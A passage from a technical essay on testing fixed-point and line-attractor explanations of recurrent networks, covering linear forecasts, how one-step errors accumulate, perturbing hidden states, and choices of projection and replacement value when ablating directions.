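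The mean squared difference between the two was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for moving the old one. The square roots of these are 0.08 and 0.27, and pulses in the task range from −1 to 1. Always guessing zero for such a pulse would give a mean squared error of 0.33. The chain captures most of both transitions, but it moves the old value only roughly. The network's own mean squared error on the task is about 0.0000001, so the chain could not replace it.

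The chain also starts only after the pulse has ended. Sussillo and Barak ran the full network during the pulse because the input was strong, so this tests how the network settles afterwards but not the input Jacobian.

### One word and a whole review

The sentiment networks show most clearly how one-step and many-step forecasts can differ. The main example is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common gated recurrent architecture. For each word in a set of test reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started from the network's actual state and predicted the next hidden state with the linear model at the nearest fixed point. The error was around 10% of the length of the state vector.

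When run for many steps without correction, the linear dynamics produced trajectories that diverged from the network's. The linearised network was also much worse than the original at classifying reviews. However, a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM.

These results don't conflict. The 10% figure measures the accuracy of the Jacobians over a single word, with the state corrected before each prediction. The divergence shows that the remaining errors build up when they aren't corrected, and the poor classification shows that they build up in directions that affect the answer. The directly trained model shows that a linear system can do the task, so the linearised network's poor classification can't be explained by a limit common to all linear systems. But this success isn't evidence that the LSTM works linearly, because training adjusts the linear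 model's weights only until the final answers are right, and its eigenvalues need not match those of the LSTM.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a network stores a value in a mode whose true eigenvalue is 0.99, but the linear model's eigenvalue for that mode is 1. The model's prediction is wrong by only 1% after one step. The network keeps 90% of the value after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and $0.99^{175} \approx 17\%$ after 175 (the length of an average Yelp review), while the model still predicts 100%.

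This kind of error can reverse a decision. Suppose the first 100 words of a 175-word review each add 1 to the total and the last 75 each subtract 1. The linear model ends at +25 and classifies the review as positive. In the network, the effects of the early words have faded more than those of the late ones. The early words contribute about +30 and the late words about −53, so the total is about −23 and the network classifies the review as negative.

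To see how one-step errors combine in general, let $e_t$ be the difference between the network's state and an uncorrected forecast. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the error that the linear model makes in step $t$ if it starts from the network's actual state. With a single expansion point,

$$e_t = J e_{t-1} + \epsilon_t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} J^{\,T-t}\,\epsilon_t .$$

Each forecast step adds a new error and carries the old ones forward. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) separates these two effects in neural networks that simulate chaotic systems. It notes that training and validation control only the new error, and that researchers rarely examine the Jacobians that carry the old ones forward.

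The sum has the same form as the network's response to a series of inputs, so one-step errors act like unwanted inputs, and their effect on the forecast depends on which modes they excite. If the same error is repeated at every step in a mode with eigenvalue 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the single error. In a mode with a time constant of 1,000 steps, like the slowest one in the sentiment LSTM, the total reaches about 160 times the single error after 175 steps, or typically about 12 times if the error's sign is random at each step.

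An average one-step error of 10% is therefore a poor guide to the forecast error over a whole review. The part of the error in fast modes will disappear within a few words, but a small consistent part in the slowest mode can ruin the forecast. It would be more informative to report the dot product of each one-step error with the left eigenvector of the slowest mode, and whether these dot products average to zero. For some networks, this should be reported for several modes. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, found two modes that last about as long as a document in networks that sort texts into three categories, and three in networks with four categories.

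### Baselines for judging a forecast

The state of a network that stores a memory barely changes much of the time, so a forecast of no change can be hard to beat. If a typical word moves the sentiment LSTM's state by 10% of the state vector's length, that forecast would also have a 10% error. Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't report this baseline, so their figure is hard to judge. One could divide the error by the distance the state moved in that step. A forecast of no change would then score 1, and the linear model would have to score well below 1.

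A linear model fitted by regression is a more demanding baseline. It has the same form as the Jacobian model, but its matrices are chosen to best predict the next state across many recorded sequences. If the Jacobian model forecasts new sequences about as well as the fitted one, that is impressive, because its matrices come from derivatives at a single point. If the fitted model does much better, the network may be close to linear over the states it visits, but the chosen fixed point is a poor place to compute the derivatives. If both do badly, no single linear model describes the network well.

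For a long forecast, such a baseline can be fitted to predict a single step and then applied repeatedly, or fitted to predict the state many steps ahead directly. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) compares these approaches in a simulated nonlinear system, using variables chosen so that they evolve linearly apart from noise. Repeating a one-step model gave the lowest error, and predicting the distant state directly gave the highest. But the forecasting test is meant to find out whether a trained network evolves linearly, so it is safer to fit both baselines and compare the Jacobian model with the better one.

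Neither baseline tests whether the location of the fixed point matters. To test this, one can repeat the forecast with Jacobians from a different fixed point, or from an ordinary state that the network visits. If those forecasts are just as good, the result supports approximate linearity but is not evidence that the chosen point is special.

### Recomputing the Jacobian along the way

An obvious way to improve a long forecast is to update the Jacobian as the state moves. Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics*, studied this in predictive coding networks, whose activity settles by reducing the mismatch between each layer and a prediction from the layer before. They let a network come to rest, forced its output towards a target, and compared how it settled with an approximation that used the Jacobians from the resting state.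 The two differed more when the push was larger, the network deeper or the units more nonlinear. Recomputing the Jacobians reduced the difference, as did moving the target in small stages. (Some of the difference has another cause, because the approximation also simplifies how error signals reach each layer.)

Despite these differences, networks trained with the approximation classified images about as well as networks trained with the full dynamics and the same staged targets. In the sentiment LSTM, by contrast, the states agreed fairly well at each step but the classifications did not, so one kind of agreement cannot be inferred from the other.

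Recomputing the Jacobian also weakens the test of a fixed-point explanation. If researchers recompute it at the network's actual state at every step, they can forecast almost any smooth network, whether or not it has fixed points. They should therefore expand around fixed or slow points, as in the moving-average chain, and report how many points the forecast needed.

The Continuous Thought Machine is a difficult case because its fixed point moves at every tick. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* compares the linear model with the measured motion over one tick. The largest eigenvalue had a median magnitude of 0.14, and the distance to the fixed point shrank by a median factor of 0.11. These values could have disagreed, because the Jacobian stretches some displacements by a median factor of 3.2 in one step across the trained network's fixed points, even though every displacement eventually decays.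 Still, similar medians don't show that the forecast is accurate for each image.

A forecast from the same Jacobians failed over many ticks. Their structure resembles a chain that passes activity from one pattern of neurons to the next. If this chain explained the waves of activity that travel across the network, neurons further along it should peak later. But the rank correlation between a neuron's position in the chain and its peak time was −0.08, practically zero. The paper's explanation is that the Jacobian changes at every tick, so the chain at any one moment can't determine a pattern that spans many ticks.

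### Eigenvalues and longer sequences

Sometimes the eigenvalues alone are enough to forecast a network's behaviour. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) trained a small recurrent network on strings of the form $a^n b^n$ (some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s). The network learned to count up and then down, according to the summary in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*. An earlier technical report by Rodriguez, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), gives the eigenvalues of four such networks, each with two hidden units. The networks had to predict the next symbol, and a network succeeded if it predicted the end of the string after the right number of *b*s.

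In the successful networks, the state approaches a stable fixed point while the input is *a*, and each *a* multiplies its distance from that point by an eigenvalue $\lambda_a$. When the input changes to *b*, the state moves close to a saddle point, and each *b* multiplies its distance from the saddle by $\lambda_b$. The network predicts the end of the string once the state is far enough from the saddle. After $n$ *a*s and $m$ *b*s, this distance is roughly proportional to $|\lambda_a|^n |\lambda_b|^m$. The end can come at $m = n$ for every $n$ only if $\lambda_a\lambda_b = 1$.

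| Network | $\lambda_a$ | $\lambda_b$ | Product | Largest $n$ handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | 8 |
| 2 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 7 |
| 4 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | 25 |

Networks 2 and 4 have products close to 1 and handle much longer strings than the others. Network 2 had seen strings only up to $n = 11$ in training. (Network 1 has no repelling point under *b*, so its $\lambda_b$ comes from the point where the state moves least.)

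The same reasoning roughly predicts where each successful network should fail. The number of *b*s that cancels $n$ *a*s is $n \ln(1/|\lambda_a|) / \ln|\lambda_b|$, which differs from $n$ by one whole symbol at about $n = 12$ for network 2 and $n = 20$ for network 4. The actual limits are 16 and 25, so the predictions are somewhat too low but rank the networks correctly. We should expect some discrepancy because the calculation doesn't account for exactly where the state lands when the input changes from *a* to *b*.

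Four networks are a small sample, and they differed in their training sets and settings. Rodriguez also derived the criterion from the same table that supports it. Better evidence is that network 2 correctly predicted the end of strings such as *aabaabbb*, which mix the two letters and were not in its training set. If each *a* contracts the distance and each *b* expands it by a matching factor, the count should survive some mixing.

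DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, tracked the linear model's largest eigenvalue during training. Their networks had to respond to one symbol differently in the two halves of a repeating 10-step "day", without receiving the time as an input. Early in training, the fixed point for that symbol attracts nearby states, so any oscillation dies away and the network's state no longer carries information about the time. The linear model predicts that oscillations stop dying away when the eigenvalue's magnitude reaches 1. Across 15 training runs, the magnitude was, on average, close to 1 when accuracy on the time-dependent responses passed 75%. An unstable fixed point does not guarantee a steady cycle, so they also ran the networks and confirmed that the cycles exist.

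When they lengthened the training sequences from 60 steps to 180, accuracy passed 75% at a higher average eigenvalue. They think this is because the cycle's period must be more precise for a longer sequence. A network with a period of 10.1 steps instead of 10 is 0.6 of a step late after 60 steps and 1.8 steps late after 180.

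## Pushing the state along chosen directions

A state push, unlike a forecast, changes what the network does. The experimenter adds a chosen vector to the hidden state at one moment, lets the network run, and compares the result with the linear model's prediction. Ordinary inputs move the state in only a few directions, but a push can move it in any direction. It can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the same recordings, as it did for networks P and Q.

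### The procedure

1. Run the network on a real input sequence and record its state $h_t$ at a chosen step.
2. Choose a unit vector $d$ and a size $\epsilon$, and change the state to $h_t + \epsilon d$.
3. Let the network continue with the same inputs and the same noise as in the original run.
4. At each later step, subtract the original state from the pushed one to get the displacement, and record the change in the output.
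5. Repeat with the opposite sign, with other sizes, at other times in the trial and in other trials.
6. Repeat everything with matched controls, some in random directions and some in directions that should have no lasting effect.

Using the same noise matters most for networks with a line attractor, because noise along the line accumulates. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, two runs with separate noise will typically differ by about 0.14 after 100 steps, even without a push.

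A network that controls something, such as a character in a game, affects its own later inputs. The experimenter can replay the recorded inputs, which tests the network alone, or let the game respond, which tests the network and the game together. A report should state which method the experimenter used.

### What a fixed-point explanation predicts

Near a fixed point, a push behaves like the immediate effect of an input. After $k$ steps, the displacement should be

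$$\delta_k \approx \epsilon \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a^\top d).$$

After a push along a line attractor, the state should stay where the push put it, and the output should remain shifted. Two equal pushes should move the state twice as far as one, at least until it reaches the end of the line.

A push along a decaying mode should have no lasting effect. The eigenvalue also predicts how fast the displacement shrinks. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, less than 0.1% of it should remain after 10 steps. A displacement that shrinks much more slowly than predicted is evidence against the explanation, even if it eventually disappears.

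At a saddle, pushing the state in opposite directions along the repelling direction should lead it to different memories. If the repelling eigenvalue is $\lambda_u$, a push of size $\epsilon$ takes about $\ln(D/\epsilon)/\ln\lambda_u$ steps to grow to a distance $D$ from the saddle. Halving the push therefore delays the departure by $\ln 2/\ln\lambda_u$ steps, or about seven steps for an eigenvalue of 1.1.

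A state $h$ from a real run will usually already be some distance from the saddle $h^*$. The sign of $\ell_u^\top(h-h^*)$, where $\ell_u$ is the left eigenvector of the repelling mode, gives the side of the saddle the state is on. As long as the linear model holds, a push should change the outcome only if it reverses that sign.

### The left eigenvector sets the lasting effect

A push at right angles to an attractor can change the memory, and assuming that it can't is the most common error in designing these experiments. In the two-unit network described earlier, a push along $(0,1)$ is orthogonal to the attractor but moves the memory as far as an equal push along $(1,0)$.

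The table compares four pushes of length 1 in this network.

| Direction of the push | Angle to the attractor | Immediate change in unit 1 | Lasting change in the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 45° | 0.71 | 0 |

The pushes along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ make the same angle with the attractor and have the same immediate effect on unit 1. But the push along $(1,1)$ has the largest lasting effect possible for its length, while the push along $(1,-1)$ has no lasting effect. A control push that should leave the memory unchanged must therefore be orthogonal to the left eigenvector, $(1,1)$, rather than to the attractor.

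Pushes in random directions can also move the state along a line attractor, so they are not always safe controls. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, which tests a proposed line attractor by briefly stimulating neurons, predicts that a random push will barely move the state along the line. That is true if the left and right eigenvectors are nearly parallel. In 100 dimensions, an average random push then moves the state along the line only 8% as far as an equal push along the attractor. But if the eigenvectors are 80° apart, the left one must be 5.8 times as long as in the parallel case to keep their dot product at 1, and the 8% rises to 46%. It is therefore better to calculate the predicted effect of each random push than to assume it is zero.

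A related mistake is to choose which units to push by looking at which ones respond to the memory. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, studied networks whose recurrent weights have low rank:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{K} m^{(p)} n^{(p)\top}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of units and $K$ is much smaller. The recurrent input to every unit depends on the activities only through the $K$ weighted sums $n^{(p)\top} r$. A push orthogonal to all the vectors $n^{(p)}$ leaves these sums unchanged, so it decays at the rate of a single unit. The vectors $m^{(p)}$ determine how each unit responds to the memory, and they can point in quite different directions from the $n^{(p)}$.

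To demonstrate this, Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-2 network on a 2-bit flip-flop task and added 100 units that responded to the memory but had zeros in both $n^{(p)}$. They also added random connections throughout the network, roughly twice as strong as the structured ones. Pushing the original units changed the memory, but pushing the added units did not, and the network soon returned to its earlier state after the push ended.

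This result follows almost directly from how the researchers built the network, so it doesn't show that training produces such units. In networks they trained on the 3-bit task, the input weights and the entries of $m$ and $n$ correlated strongly across units (between 0.87 and 0.97), and few if any units responded to the memory without affecting it. Choosing units by their responses might work in those networks, but it would fail in a network, or a brain, with many redundant units.

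### Tests around the flip-flop saddles

In their flip-flop network, Sussillo and Barak started runs just off each of the 16 saddles with one unstable direction, displacing the state along that direction. The resulting trajectories connected the saddles to the memories. This test shows where the state goes after it leaves the neighbourhood of a saddle, which the linear model alone can't show. It doesn't show that the network uses the saddles, because runs started near the two apparently useless fixed points also led to memories.

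Their other test examined more directly whether the network uses a saddle to switch between memories. They took the input pulse that normally switches the memory from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and increased it in small steps from 0 to its normal size of 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle, and then it switched to the new memory.

This is good evidence that the saddle lies on the border between those two memories, but weaker evidence that normal switching passes near it. A saddle attracts states along the border, so any pulse that is barely strong enough to switch the memory, or barely too weak, should bring the state near it. A full-strength pulse could carry the state across the border far from the saddle. The test covers only one of the 24 transitions that change a single bit.

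The timing of the switch would provide a sharper test. A network with one unit shows why. Let its update be $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, with no input. It has stable fixed points at about 0.958 and −0.958, which serve as memories, and an unstable one at 0, which is the border between them. (With only one dimension, the border point has no attracting directions, so it isn't strictly a saddle.) The eigenvalue is 0.17 at each memory and 2 at the border. Starting at the positive memory, downward pushes of different sizes have these effects:

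| Push | Final memory | Steps to get within 0.01 of it | Steps the linear model at the starting memory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | positive | 3 | 2 |
| −0.90 | positive | 7 | 3 |
| −0.95 | positive | 10 | 3 |
| −0.96 | negative | 11 | 3, back to the positive memory |
| −1.00 | negative | 7 | 3, back to the positive memory |

As in the flip-flop network, the linear model at the memory does not predict the switch. It also does not predict the long delays on either side of the switch, but the eigenvalue at the border does. Because this eigenvalue is 2, each halving of the distance from the border should add about one step. The push of −0.95 leaves the state 7.7 times closer to the border than the push of −0.90, which should add $\log_2 7.7 \approx 2.9$ steps, close to the three it actually adds.

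In the flip-flop network, one could similarly plot the switching time against the logarithm of the difference between the pulse size and the threshold. The slope should match the repelling eigenvalue of the saddle. A close match would be strong evidence for the fixed-point explanation, because the eigenvalue is computed from derivatives at a single point, while the switching time is measured by running the network. One could also test normal switching by pushing the state back across the border just after a full-strength pulse ends. The memory should then keep the value it had before the pulse. If the state is close enough to the saddle for the linear model to hold, the left eigenvector at the saddle should predict how large the push has to be.

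### Choosing the size of a push

A push has to be large enough to stand out from rounding errors and the state's own drift, but small enough for the linear model to hold. The best way to find this range is to try many push sizes $\epsilon$ and divide each resulting displacement by $\epsilon$. In the linear range, the result doesn't depend on $\epsilon$.

Pushing the state both ways along a direction provides another check. Under the linear model, opposite pushes cause opposite changes, so the two changes should sum to zero. Any remainder measures the curvature. Averaging the lengths of the two changes is a poor substitute, because two identical changes would give the same average as two opposite ones.

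Chen and Liu (2026) show in *Compact but Moving* that the size of a push can matter a lot. Their recurrent networks have a hidden state of 192 entries and predict how two discs will move and collide in a box. Earlier work had found that a single change to the state, called a patch, could make such a network predict the motion that would follow from a different velocity.

For each state they tested, Chen and Liu chose 52 directions: 32 were random, and the rest included directions that the linear model predicted would have very large or very small effects. They pushed the state both ways along each direction, by 10% of the length of the patch, and measured the change in the next eight predictions. They then ranked the directions by predicted and by measured effect. In every group of tests, the median correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.9994. For 52 directions, a correlation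 of 0.9994 is equivalent to about seven swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

The linear model did much worse on the full patch. Its median error was between 19% and 116% of the actual change in the predictions, depending on the network and on whether the discs' future collisions changed. Predicting no change would give an error of 100%. The tests differed in more than size, since Chen and Liu applied the small pushes at other states, including the patched one. Even so, accuracy for small pushes doesn't guarantee accuracy for a change large enough to alter the behaviour of interest.

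A correlation between rankings doesn't test whether the predicted sizes are right. The 32 random directions aren't typical, because Chen and Liu first removed the components with the strongest predicted effects. They also took the derivatives along the network's runs rather than at fixed points, so the result doesn't support any particular fixed-point explanation.

Their work also shows why one should measure the whole displacement. The patch lies in a four-dimensional plane, but one step later only 0.8% to 13.7% of the squared displacement remained in that plane. Multiplying the plane by the network's Jacobians gave a new plane that contained 87% to 97% of it. Someone who measured only the original plane might wrongly conclude that the patch had decayed.

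Chen and Liu compared the displacement that the Jacobians predicted with three controls of the same length. One control came from a patch with its sign reversed, one from a patch meant for the wrong disc, and one from a different direction in the original plane. The predicted displacement preserved much of the patch's effect in all 18 groups of tests, but only 16 groups met all the requirements, which included these comparisons.

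When no existing patch sets the scale, researchers can choose the size of a push by its local effect. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, did this with looped networks that solve puzzles on a grid by repeatedly updating a state for every cell. They added noise to the state of one cell to see how far its effects spread. For mazes and Sudokus, they chose a noise level that weakened the prediction at the disturbed cell by roughly 30%. They treated effects below 10% as too diluted to interpret, because a disturbance that hardly affects its own cell can easily be mistaken for one with broad influence. This calibration did not depend on the spread they wanted to measure, so they could not tune it to get the result they expected.

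### States the network does not normally visit

A push can have a large, repeatable effect through a route that the network doesn't use in the task. Suppose the two-unit network gains a third unit that feeds into unit 1 but receives no input and stays at zero unless pushed. Pushing the third unit would change the memory by the amount the left eigenvector predicts, even though this unit has no effect during the task.

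To detect when a push takes the network's state outside its normal range, one can record states from many ordinary runs and measure the distance from each pushed state to the nearest recorded one. If that distance is larger than it is for 95% of states from held-out ordinary runs, the pushed state is probably outside the range. One should repeat this check at every later step, because the state can be inside the range just after the push and leave it afterward.

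Euclidean distance can understate how unusual a push is when the state hardly varies in that direction. A push of 0.5 may be small compared with the overall spread of states, but it is ten standard deviations long if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.05. It therefore helps to divide the displacement along each principal component (one of the directions that successively account for the most variance) by the standard deviation of ordinary states along that component.

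Matched random pushes are especially likely to move the state outside its normal range. If three dimensions contain most of the variation in a 100-unit network, a random push has on average only 3% of its squared length in those dimensions. An explanation could pass its test only because the pushes it predicts to be effective keep the network closer to its ordinary states than the control pushes do. A second set of random directions, drawn from the space that ordinary states occupy, guards against this.

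Another option is to replace the state with one from a different run, which the network can reach, although perhaps not with the current input. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tried this on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped network with a slowly updated high-level state and a quickly updated low-level one. When they replaced the high-level state during a Sudoku with one from another puzzle, the answer shifted towards the other puzzle and even overwrote some of the given digits. Within the same puzzle, putting a later high-level state into an earlier step slightly improved accuracy, and the reverse reduced it.

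Their maze results show why the timing of a replacement matters. Replacing the low-level state from the fourth step onwards cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it cut the share by 26 points. The network computes its answer directly from the high-level state, so after a replacement at the last step it has no further steps in which to recover. The drop shows that the readout depends on that state but reveals little about the dynamics.

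### Why recovery does not identify the attractor

When a network returns to its earlier course after a push, researchers often conclude that they have found the attractor behind its behaviour. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report such a recovery in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, along with a reason to interpret it cautiously. They trained recurrent networks to navigate mazes and play simple video games. Each network played the same level several times and kept its hidden state between attempts. Once it had learned the level, its hidden state settled into a loop that it repeated on every attempt.

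Li and colleagues then added random Gaussian noise to the hidden state. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to the loop. In two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, it wandered for much longer and in some levels came back only partly. They suggest that these games depend more on reacting to moving objects, so the inputs repeat less regularly. Their plots show the state in only a few dimensions, which could hide a lasting displacement in other dimensions. However, Li and colleagues also measured the distance between pairs of runs after a tiny push. This distance shrank on average in trained networks but grew in untrained ones.

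This supports the claim that training made the loops stable. But repeated inputs can create a stable loop in any network that contracts, meaning that its states move closer together under the same input. To see how many such loops there were, Li and colleagues started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one successful attempt. The states settled into many different loops. Most were "ghost orbits", the paper's term for loops that are stable under the replayed observations but produce the wrong actions, so the network could not sustain them in a real game. A network on a ghost orbit would also recover from a small push, so a recovery test also needs a check that the loop produces the right behaviour.

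In other networks, repeated input restores the state after a perturbation. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained looped networks on small mazes and tested them on larger ones. Some networks received the maze at every step, and others received it only at the start. After 50 steps, the researchers added noise to the internal state, set it to zero, or replaced it with the state from another maze. Only the networks that kept receiving the maze recovered.

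After its state has been wiped, a network without access to the maze can't work out the answer, but one that still receives the maze can start again. Its recovery therefore doesn't show that it stored the answer in an attractor that resisted the disturbance. Access to the input doesn't guarantee recovery, though. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model receives the puzzle repeatedly, yet a state from another Sudoku changed its answer.

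Recovery in the maze networks also doesn't show that they follow a reliable method. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) varied properties of the test mazes other than size and found that the earlier networks failed in several ways. It concludes that it is still uncertain whether any of them learned an algorithm.

Stability is a poor guide to whether the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's answer is right. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the model sometimes converges to a fixed point that does not solve the Sudoku. If pushed slightly away from such a point, the model would probably return to it as convincingly as it would to the correct answer. On very easy puzzles, the model often reached the correct answer and then drifted away, staying there only about 75% of the time.

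Recovery can be even less informative when training encourages it directly. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) describes puzzle networks trained with random starting states and added noise so that they reach good attractors more easily. A test of the mechanism has to measure where the state returns to and how quickly, and compare both with the explanation's predictions.

For a line attractor, where the state returns is especially informative. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* reports that when researchers briefly inhibited neurons in mice, the activity left a proposed line attractor and returned to the nearest fixed point on it. They did this at several positions along the line, which is much better evidence than a single recovery. A model fitted to activity from undisturbed periods also predicted the path back. But the state does not return to the nearest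 point on every line attractor. In the two-unit network, a state pushed to $(0,1)$ ends at $(1,0)$, although the nearest point on the attractor is $(0,0)$. The left eigenvector gives the correct end point in both cases.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, compared pushes along and across a proposed line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus. They recorded neurons while a mouse watched other mice fight, and fitted a model with one slow and one fast dimension. They then used light to stimulate the five neurons that contributed most to one of these dimensions. Each pulse to the slow-dimension neurons moved the activity further along the line, until it levelled off after the third pulse. Pulses to the fast-dimension neurons had only a brief effect. When the researchers moved the activity along the line and then pushed it across,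 it returned to its new position and not to the original baseline, which rules out a simple return to one resting state. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not move the activity along either one. The stimulated slow-dimension neurons were about as active as they had been while the mouse watched a fight, so the results are less likely to be due to abnormal activity in those neurons. This is strong evidence that the activity has the dynamics of an approximate line attractor. However, the stimulation did not visibly change the mouse's behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the attractor.

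## Removing directions, units and connections the explanation names

An ablation is a more direct test than a state push of whether a behaviour depends on a mechanism. The experimenter removes something that the network needs, according to the explanation, and measures what the network can no longer do.

A removal test requires choosing what to remove, what to replace it with, and whether to do this once or at every step. Different choices can give opposite results, even in a network with one or two units.

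### Removing a direction

An experimenter can remove a unit, a connection, an input or a direction in state space. Removing a unit is a special case of removing a direction, since each unit's activity is one coordinate of the state. Changing connections can also have much the same effect. If the previous state affects the next one only through a weight matrix $W$, then replacing $W$ with $W(I-uu^\top)$, where $u$ has length 1, stops activity along $u$ from influencing the next state. The readout still receives that activity, which is the only difference from removing $u$ from the state at every step. (Gated networks also copy part of the old state forward directly, so editing one matrix isn't equivalent.)

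Fixed-point explanations mostly name directions, such as the right eigenvector $r$ that points along a line attractor. The obvious way to remove it is the orthogonal projection $I-rr^\top$, which subtracts the state's component along $r$. But the stored value is $\ell\cdot h$, where $\ell$ is the left eigenvector. The oblique projection $I-r\ell^\top$ measures the stored value with $\ell$ and subtracts that amount along $r$. (Here $r$ has length 1 and $\ell\cdot r=1$.)

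In the two-unit network, $r=(1,0)$ and $\ell=(1,1)$. From the state $(2,1)$, which stores 3, the two projections give:

| Removal | State just afterwards | Stored value | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Orthogonal, $I-rr^\top$ | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Oblique, $I-r\ell^\top$ | (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The orthogonal projection silences unit 1, but unit 2 still holds 1 of the 3 and feeds it back into unit 1. An experimenter who used this projection would see a third of the memory survive and might wrongly conclude that the network has a second memory outside the line attractor.

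The oblique projection removes the memory completely and leaves the other mode unchanged, but it moves the state by 3 instead of 2. If $\ell$ and $r$ are nearly at right angles, it can move the state far outside its normal range. An orthogonal projection along $\ell$ takes $(2,1)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$. This removes the memory with the smallest possible change, about 2.1, but disturbs the other mode.

### What to put in its place

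Setting the stored value to zero is only one option. More generally, one can replace it with any value $v$:

$$h' = h + (v-\ell^\top h)\,r .$$

The value $v$ could be zero, the mean over many runs, or the value from another run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests proposed circuits in language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary choice because a component's neutral value may not be zero. Zeroing a component removes both its average contribution and its variation between inputs, while inserting the mean removes only the variation (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025).

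Replacing a unit's activity can strengthen the signal the replacement is supposed to remove. Suppose the activity is 3 in one condition and 5 in another. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) rescales activity so that the first condition is at +1, the second at −1 and the midpoint at 0. Zero activity is then at +4. If the unit's effect is linear, silencing it signals the first condition four times as strongly as the unit's normal activity in that condition does.

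The one-unit network $h_t=\tanh(2h_{t-1})$ shows how much the choice can affect a score. It has memories at 0.958 and −0.958. Suppose it holds the positive memory in 75% of runs and the negative memory in the rest, so its mean activity is 0.479, and suppose the experimenter replaces its activity once.

| Replacement | New activity | What happens next | Runs that end with the right memory |
|---|---|---|---|
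| Zero | 0 | Stays on the border until noise moves it either way | 50% |
| Mean over runs | 0.479 | Goes to the positive memory | 75% |
| Value from another run | 0.958 or −0.958 | Keeps the other run's memory | 62.5% |

All three replacements destroy the original memory, yet the scores range from 50% to 75%. Complete removal therefore may not give a score of 50%, so the experimenter has to work out what score to expect.

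The differences between replacements can be just as large in trained networks. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a proposed circuit in a transformer and replaced everything else. The transformer's original prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs. Zeros score better partly because they also remove components that work against the right answer. Reporting results for several replacements is safer than choosing the one that favours the explanation.

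### Once or at every step

Removing a direction once tests whether the network depends on the information stored along it at that moment. If a sentiment network keeps a running total, clearing the total halfway through a review should erase the effect of the first half, but the network should still add up the rest. Clearing it before every word should leave only the effect of the last word.

Li and colleagues replaced the hidden state of their game-playing networks once, at the start of a run. From an ordinary start, a network typically took about 250 steps to settle into its loop. Starting it in a hidden state from a run that had already settled reduced this to about 50. When they randomised the dimensions of that state that a correlation analysis had ranked highest, the time went back up to about 250 steps. Randomising all the other dimensions instead left it at 50. The highest-ranked dimensions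 therefore held the information that shortened settling, and the network could use it without the rest of the state.

Removal at every step is a stronger intervention than a single removal because the network can't restore what was removed. But it can also conceal a poor choice of projection. In the two-unit network, repeating the orthogonal projection after every step reduces the stored value from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and the memory soon vanishes, even though a single projection leaves a third of it.

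Ablating a direction at every step creates a new network, which applies the original update and then projects out that direction. This network may have different fixed points, so one should search for them again before interpreting its behaviour.

### Removing negation from a sentiment network

The line-attractor explanation of sentiment networks did not explain how they handle phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied this in a GRU (a gated recurrent network somewhat simpler than an LSTM) trained on Yelp reviews. To find words that change how the network responds to the words after them, they calculated how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes the input Jacobian. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely".

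These modifier words push the state off the line attractor, and it returns over the next 5 to 10 steps. During those steps, words change the running total by different amounts than usual. After "not", for example, positive words raise it less or even lower it. Two dimensions, which the researchers made orthogonal to the line attractor, account for 96.2% of the variance in the states that modifier words produce.

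If the explanation is right, removing these dimensions should stop the network from handling context but leave it able to add up the sentiment of single words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this by projecting the state out of the modifier subspace at every step, using three dimensions for the subspace instead of two. Normally, the network's output over time differs greatly between "This movie is awesome", "This movie is not awesome" and "This movie is extremely awesome". With the subspace removed, the outputs for the three sentences became nearly the same, and the network still added up the sentiment words.

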